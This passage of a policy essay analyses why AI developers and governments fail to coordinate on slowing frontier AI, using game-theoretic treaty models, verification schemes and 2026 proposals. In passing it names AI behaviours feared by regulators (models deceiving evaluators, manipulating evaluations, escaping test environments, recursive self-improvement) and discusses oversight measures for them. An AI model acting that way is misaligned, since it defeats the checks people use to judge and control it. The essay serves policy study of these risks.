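The companies' own statements are the most direct evidence on the last test. OpenAI's November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards" and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company trapped by competition would describe its situation this way. However, Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before it addressed safety, which weakens the case a little. If he is right, rivals limit how far OpenAI can slow down but don't prevent it from starting.

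In January, Amodei said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Competition can explain why he thinks a pause is infeasible, but not why he thinks it is undesirable. He rejects a pause partly because he wants AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely, so he would presumably reject a long one even if Anthropic had no rivals. His opposition to a pause therefore now fits the disagreement explanation. The failure-to-act explanation fits his position on pacing, because he wants slower progress than competition allows.

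Changes in a company's lead roughly indicate how it would act without rivals. A company worried about AI risks should become more careful when it is far ahead and less careful when someone catches up. Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, when it had a lead of several months, and gave up a good part of that lead. This fits the prediction. Brin's demand for speed in April, when Google was falling behind, shows that rivals affect Google's pace, but an unworried company that wanted customers would have hurried too. It would be useful to compare what each company does the next time it has a clear lead.

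### Governments

One test for a company is whether it asks its government to restrain the other companies. Governments have no higher authority to ask, so the equivalent test for a government is whether it seeks a treaty. The harm a government fears may also be quite different from the harm a company fears.

Bessent argued that the United States cannot pause AI development because China would carry on and might pull ahead. This is the clearest example of fear of a rival. He did not say that AI was safe, and he left open whether he would want a pause that China joined. His answer would show whether he wants to pause but feels unable to, or prefers to race.

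Bessent's premise is also open to dispute. In the 2025 discussion under Sharpe's post, a commenter, Larks, suggested that an American pause might also slow China, because Chinese developers follow the leaders by copying their models and smuggling their chips. Shulman saw some truth in this but still expected the gap to close. Two officials could agree entirely about the danger of AI but disagree about a pause because they predict different responses from China.

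Trump's statements combine doubt about the harm with a wish to win. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes Trump's response to Amodei's proposal, "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is a hoax has no reason to give up a lead to prevent it, so on that subject the disagreement explanation fits him even without considering competition with China.

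His administration has still acted as though some dangers are real. In May the White House wanted to see new models before their release and to be able to block them, and it blocked a wider release of Mythos. It also talked to China about restricting access to powerful models, and the two countries later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. None of this requires American companies to develop AI more slowly. Officials who fear that criminals will misuse a model can keep it from the public and still want the next one as soon as possible. The administration's conduct suggests that it takes misuse seriously but is much less concerned about losing control of AI.

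Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, has objected to AI restrictions on different grounds at different times. In May 2025 he said that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry but that people had exaggerated it far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he said of a proposed testing agency, "China's gonna win if we do this." In September he invited the two leading companies to slow down on their own. That invitation is hard to reconcile with his fear of China, since America's lead would shrink just as much from a voluntary slowdown as from one required by law. He may have expected the companies to refuse. If he didn't, his main objection seems to be to regulation, with China as a supporting argument.

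The Chinese reaction resembled Sacks's charge against Anthropic. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American dominance. Both statements are about American motives rather than the danger of AI. Amodei gave the suspicion some basis by asking for cooperation and tighter export controls in the same plan. Offering limits that did not lock China into second place would better test Chinese beliefs about that danger.

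Companies and governments therefore seem to fail to coordinate for different reasons. Leaders at Anthropic, and less clearly at OpenAI, say they want slower progress for everyone, and they have made some sacrifices and accepted some outside checks. The power to bind their American rivals belongs to the US government, where President Trump doubts the worst harms and Treasury Secretary Bessent fears China. Treaties with inspectors might ease Bessent's fear, but they would not address Trump's doubt.

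The US government is also divided. In September, some members of Congress urged the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Business Times reports that the Democrats' victories in the November elections have made a safety law more likely. If Congress passes one over the White House's objections, American companies could face common limits before the two governments reach any agreement.

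## Which remedies follow from each explanation

A remedy has to address the step at which coordination failed, whether that was judging the harm, learning what others want, agreeing on terms or keeping to them. In the earlier mixed pair, one developer put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other at 20. Inspections would not help them, because the first developer did not want a treaty at all. Two developers who both put the chance at 5 per cent would want a treaty, but a scientific report would not stop either of them from breaking it.

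### Evidence that sceptics could accept

Remedies for disagreement try to change people's estimates of the harm, and small changes sometimes matter. In the earlier worked example, a developer starts to want a treaty when its estimate *p* passes about 2.7 per cent and stops wanting to break one at 10 per cent. Suppose a developer at 1 per cent learns of an incident that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Its estimate rises to 2.9 per cent, and it now wants a treaty. The incident would have to be eleven times as likely to move the developer from 1 to 10 per cent, where it would no longer want to break the treaty.

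Such evidence is hard to get while each company judges its own models in its own way. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but that they share no benchmark. A sceptic can therefore blame an alarming result on the test. This would be harder if outsiders ran the same tests on every company's models.

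Incident reports can reveal problems that tests miss. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei proposed in June requiring companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. The United States has also suggested that it and China notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. The two governments would have risks to discuss, because official Chinese guidance now names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

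Expert panels review this evidence for governments. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on about 100 experts and on advisers nominated by some 30 governments. A government is more likely to believe a panel that includes its own nominees. But the panel does not recommend policies, and a yearly report is slow for a field where a model can go out of date in months.

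None of this is likely to convert the most committed sceptics. In the eight-week forecasting project, the answer to one of the most informative questions would have narrowed the gap between opponents by only about one percentage point. People who are closer to changing their minds may shift much more. Amodei came to favour a slowdown after one summer of faster research and one serious incident.

### Agreements that wait for evidence

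People who disagree now can still agree on what would settle the dispute. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments should negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more skilful attempts to manipulate evaluations, or a sudden jump in computing use. When the signs appeared, both sides would slow or stop specified work before the dangerous capability arrived.

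Sceptics expect to lose little by signing an agreement to pause only if a trigger is reached, as Fist and Khan noted. Suppose each developer would lose 10 units from a pause. A developer that sees a 2 per cent chance of ever reaching the trigger expects to lose 0.2 by signing. One that sees an 80 per cent chance expects to lose 8, but thinks the pause would be worth it. The same agreement can therefore suit both, whereas under an immediate pause the sceptic would lose the full 10.

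Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, earlier designed a scheme of this kind for companies. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers do the same once they are notified. They resume after studying the capability and putting precautions in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a legal duty. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose that companies redirect their effort instead of stopping. Past an agreed threshold, government incentives would move people and computing power from the riskiest automated research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Companies would then lose less from a false alarm, so sceptics should find the trigger easier to accept.

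A conditional commitment to pause gives a company near the threshold a reason not to look very hard for the capability that would stop it. Outside testing helps, as do triggers that a company cannot easily hide, such as computing use. If the trigger is met and the evidence has persuaded the sceptic, both sides will want to pause. Otherwise, the sceptic will say that the test was faulty, and the others will need some way to make it keep its commitment.

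A named trigger still does some good. Groups in the chip game cooperated when they knew exactly where catastrophe began. Nobody can tell AI developers where it begins, but an agreed trigger would at least let them distinguish a broken promise from a difference of opinion.

### Permission to agree and a duty to comply

Companies that agree about the danger may not be legally free to act on it together. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to consider antitrust waivers. This remedy assumes the failure-to-act explanation, since a company that thinks the danger is trivial would have no reason to use a waiver.

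Critics can reasonably fear that companies would use safety talks to keep prices up or newcomers out. The government could address this by attending the talks, publishing what the companies agree and letting the waiver expire after a year or two. But a waiver that lets companies make an agreement does not give them a reason to keep it. In the worked example at 5 per cent, a developer gains 0.5 by building while its rival holds back. A fine of 0.6 would deter it if detection were certain, but if the chance of detection were one in four, the fine would have to exceed 2.

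A law can impose such a fine without any company's consent. The developer at 1 per cent has to obey the rule even though it considers it pointless. Binding law can therefore work within one country under either explanation, as long as enough legislators believe in the danger. Amodei's June proposal included compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would let the government block models. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so a treaty between them needs the consent of both.

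### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Much of the analysis so far has been about which game the actors are playing. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that scholars of international relations put too much weight on this question. Governments can write any arms or trade treaty in many ways, and they have to agree on one version before they can enforce it. Nearly every attempt at cooperation therefore starts as a bargaining problem, in which all the parties prefer several possible agreements to none but rank them differently. It then becomes an enforcement problem, which resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

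Two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to freeze the American lead, let China catch up or cap both countries at the same level. Each would have a reason to bluff about the least it would accept. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat helps in bargaining only if the United States would drop it in return for a deal. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls, which leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

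Fearon shows that a treaty can be harder to reach when governments expect to deal with each other for many years. Earlier theorists had argued that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because a government that cheats loses all the cooperation that would have followed. Fearon accepts that it makes a treaty easier to enforce.

Suppose a government would get 10 units a year from the treaty on offer. If it refused to sign for a year, getting nothing in the meantime, the other side would give way and it would then get 12 a year. If the treaty ends after year five, signing now brings 50 units and holding out brings 48. If it ends after year twenty, signing now brings 200 and holding out brings 228. Governments therefore have more reason to hold out for better terms when a treaty will last longer. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory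 does.

AI changes how governments weigh settling against waiting, because the race to develop it continues during negotiations. A government that fears a catastrophe within a few years has a strong reason to settle, but one that expects its position to improve has a reason to wait, however well it understands the danger.

### How fast inspectors must catch a cheat

Once the parties agree on terms, they need to know about violations in time to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing, or block forbidden work. It also models when a treaty based on such chips would hold.

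In the model, keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each of two powers. If one of them cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the treaty too, and both race. Winning the race is worth *U*. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. If *w* is the cheat's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, neither power gains by cheating as long as

*U*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1.

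Aarne and Petrie take *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 10 per cent as a reasonable case. The treaty then holds if *w* is below 1/1.35, or 74 per cent. The speed of detection determines *w*. A power caught cheating at once starts the race roughly level, so *w* is about 50 per cent, but it may be far ahead if it cheats unnoticed for years.

The model does not convert *w* into months. To illustrate the connection with an invented rate, suppose each month of undetected cheating raises the cheat's chance of winning by four percentage points, starting from 50%.

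| Value of winning (*U*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Treaty holds if the cheat's chance of winning is below | Longest safe delay before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | About 6 months |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | About 5 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | About 6 weeks |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | About 6 months |

Inspectors who need three months to find a secret data centre would be fast enough in three of these cases and much too slow in the fourth. When *U* is 1.5 and *p* is above one third, the treaty holds even if nobody detects anything, because a cheater certain to beat its rival would still have an expected payoff below 1. Aarne and Petrie state this limit as 1/*U*, which would be two thirds, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*.

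Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to other people than to an AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on *w* in the first case falls from 74 to 61 per cent, and inspectors have less than three months. In Papenhausen's model, fear of losing had no effect on the temptation to cheat, because cheating never led to a race. Here it does, so fear of losing gives a power more reason not to cheat.

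By the same arithmetic, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse to join, because it expects 1.08 from the race, slightly more than the treaty offers. Its rival expects only 0.27, so it could make concessions. If the two can divide the treaty's total value of 2 as they like, any split that gives the leader between 1.08 and 1.73 leaves both better off. As Fearon argues, they may agree on all of these figures and still fail to agree on a split.

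Better technology does not always make a treaty safer. Chips that only report their activity leave each side with plenty of computing power for forbidden training if the treaty collapses. Chips that block forbidden work prevent most cheating, but a state that secretly learned to defeat the locks might have a very high *w*, because it could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

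*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that inspections in a stag hunt can be far from perfect, because each side needs only enough confidence that the other is complying. In the worked example, with *p* = 20 per cent, each side needed to be about 38 per cent confident.

### The test ban and what outsiders could see

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept. If seismographs recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections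 would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 per cent chance.

The talks on a complete ban failed. In August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but allowed underground tests. The three countries stopped their atmospheric tests, whose fallout had frightened people everywhere. They kept testing underground for decades, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race. It succeeded within these limits because it banned only tests that the three countries could check.

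The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the very large training run. It needs thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and a building that satellites can photograph. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) builds on this with a plan for a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the computation in a training run, track the chips to enforce the cap, and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep the AI applications they have.

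A cap on computation limits danger only roughly. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, the parties must cut their cap to an eighth of its original level within three years to keep that capability out of reach. Restrictions on research, like a ban on underground nuclear tests, are hard to verify, because a few people working on a new idea are not easily detected from a distance.

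*Proving the Negative* considers a weaker agreement, under which each side would declare its largest training runs and let the other monitor them, with no limit on what either side trained. This would reduce surprises, but inspectors might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites serve its armed forces and how its best laboratory works. AI makes this worse because a good model can infer a lot from little data. The agreement would need a way to confirm compliance without revealing this other information, and nobody has shown that this is possible against a determined state.

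### The proposals of 2026

Amodei's September and November essays contain the most detailed plan yet from the head of a frontier developer. Several rivals quickly endorsed the September version. The plan's parts rest on different assumptions about why restraint fails.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, including desks, badges and laptops. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He describes this access as the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development, so the proposal mainly assumes that companies would slow down if they could check on each other. It would also help with disagreement, because the evaluators would see evidence about unreleased models that outsiders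 lack.

A law could address the objection about evaluators' independence, which a column in The New Indian Express repeats, by having a public body choose and pay them. Wagman raises a different problem, which is that the Chinese government would believe little of what evaluators in American laboratories told it. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators an ongoing position inside laboratories. Each government would have to let evaluators the other trusts into its laboratories, and would then worry about its secrets.

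#### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In November Amodei proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Even a fixed delay can stop a runaway loop. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. Without a wait, the company would in theory produce endless generations within a year, though something else would surely slow the process first. With a wait of three months before each step, it would produce four in two years, and never more than four a year after that.

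The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which it may lengthen. In the same example, a 14-day wait would allow about 25 generations in two years. Anthropic asks everyone to accept a longer wait than it has adopted alone, which fits the failure-to-act explanation, in which a company accepts a longer delay only if its rivals must too. The wait may also reduce disagreement by letting researchers study a model before it affects the next one. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait for much the same purpose.

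Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator becomes a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would regulate it. Congress could address part of this objection by limiting how often the agency may extend a wait and letting companies appeal to a court. It is harder to answer people who ask why China would wait, since a domestic law cannot make it do so. The best reply is that the law delays only one use of a new model. The company could still sell the model and keep using older ones, so a 90-day wait should shorten the American lead by much less than 90 days.

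#### Four levels of agreement with China

For the global part of the plan, Amodei describes four increasingly ambitious levels of agreement. Level 1 is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, level 3 is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and level 4 is a full pause. The September essay also suggests sharing incident data with Beijing, which would require far less than a speed limit.

A ban on AI assistance with bioweapons assumes the least. Neither government wants terrorists to make a plague, and neither would win the AI race by helping them. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei took the idea to the Council in September. The two governments agreed easily in 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. The objection is that compliance would be as hard to inspect as it is under the treaty banning biological weapons,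 which has never had a standing inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing that treaty. But a government that lets its companies release a model that helps make bioweapons endangers its own people, so it has a reason to comply even without inspections.

The speed limit assumes that both governments fear runaway self-improvement and fail to act only because of each other. Amodei models it on SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped long-range missiles in 1972. Satellites could count missile silos, but the column in The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one that is answering users' questions. Limits on chips or computation are easier to check, although Amodei concedes that companies may find ways round them. A crude measure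 might still reassure the two governments enough if they were in a stag hunt, but it would not in a prisoner's dilemma with a large prize.

A full pause requires the most agreement about harm and the most trust. Anthropic has said that laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Scientific American notes that the company offered treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation and inspectors did not have to keep count. A full pause would share this advantage, since any very large training run would be a violation. However, the superpowers could destroy those missiles and still feel safe with the weapons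 they kept, whereas an AI pause would require each side to give up the technology it most wants to build first.

The New Indian Express column applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's call for tighter chip controls, and classifies it as Subversion, where only the leader pauses. In that model, the trailing state stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it falls further behind. Roussel and colleagues stress that a state's choice depends on the harm it perceives. Export controls may provide more time, but they are unlikely to convince Chinese leaders that superintelligence is dangerous.

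### When the remedy does not fit

Suppose two developers who both put the risk at 5 per cent read an excellent report that confirms their estimate. Both already wanted a treaty and would still break it, so the report changes nothing. A report that raised their estimates to 9 per cent would make the race look worse to both, but each would still gain by cheating. Information ends a prisoner's dilemma only when it is strong enough to change the game, which in the worked example means raising *p* above 10 per cent.

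The opposite mistake is to offer a treaty to people who do not believe in the danger. Two developers who each put it at 1 per cent would rather race, even with perfect inspections. *Proving the Negative* makes this point: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Negotiators could spend years designing chips and inspections for an agreement that neither side wants, and any limits the two sides did sign might be too loose to restrain anyone.

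A treaty could still work when only one of the two developers thinks the risk is high. Racing together is worth 0.16 to the developer who puts the risk at 1 per cent and −1.60 to the one who puts it at 20 per cent. The worried developer could therefore give up 0.3 to compensate the sceptic and still be much better off, if it has something the sceptic values. Rich countries did something similar when they paid poorer ones to stop using CFCs. Compensation could persuade the sceptic to sign but wouldn't ensure compliance, because the sceptic would still gain 0.9 by secretly building alone. The worried developer would have to pay in instalments and stop if it caught the sceptic cheating, or threaten a penalty larger than the gain.

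The table marks the remedies that help whichever explanation is right.

| Remedy | If actors disagree about the harm | If they agree but fail to act | Helps under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | Narrow disputes about facts | Change little unless they raise *p* enough to end the temptation to cheat | No |
| Shared evaluations and incident reports | Give sceptics evidence they can check | Make warnings from rivals more credible | **Yes** |
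| Evaluators inside companies | Supply evidence about unreleased models | Check that companies keep their promises | **Yes** |
| Agreements with triggers named in advance | Cost sceptics little to sign | Settle terms early, but still need enforcement | **Yes** |
| Antitrust waivers | Have no willing users | Let companies negotiate limits | No |
| Binding national law | Restrains companies that doubt the danger, if legislators do not | Stops companies from undercutting each other | **Yes**, within one country |
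| A wait before a model helps build its successor | Gives researchers time to study the model | Slows every company that the law covers | **Yes**, within one country |
| Chip tracking and inspections | Check limits that sceptics do not want | Reassure partners and expose cheats | No |
| Treaty limits on training or speed | Find no willing parties | Bind governments that want joint restraint | No |
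| Payments and trade threats | Can bring in a government that doubts the danger | Make cheating or staying out less attractive | **Yes** |
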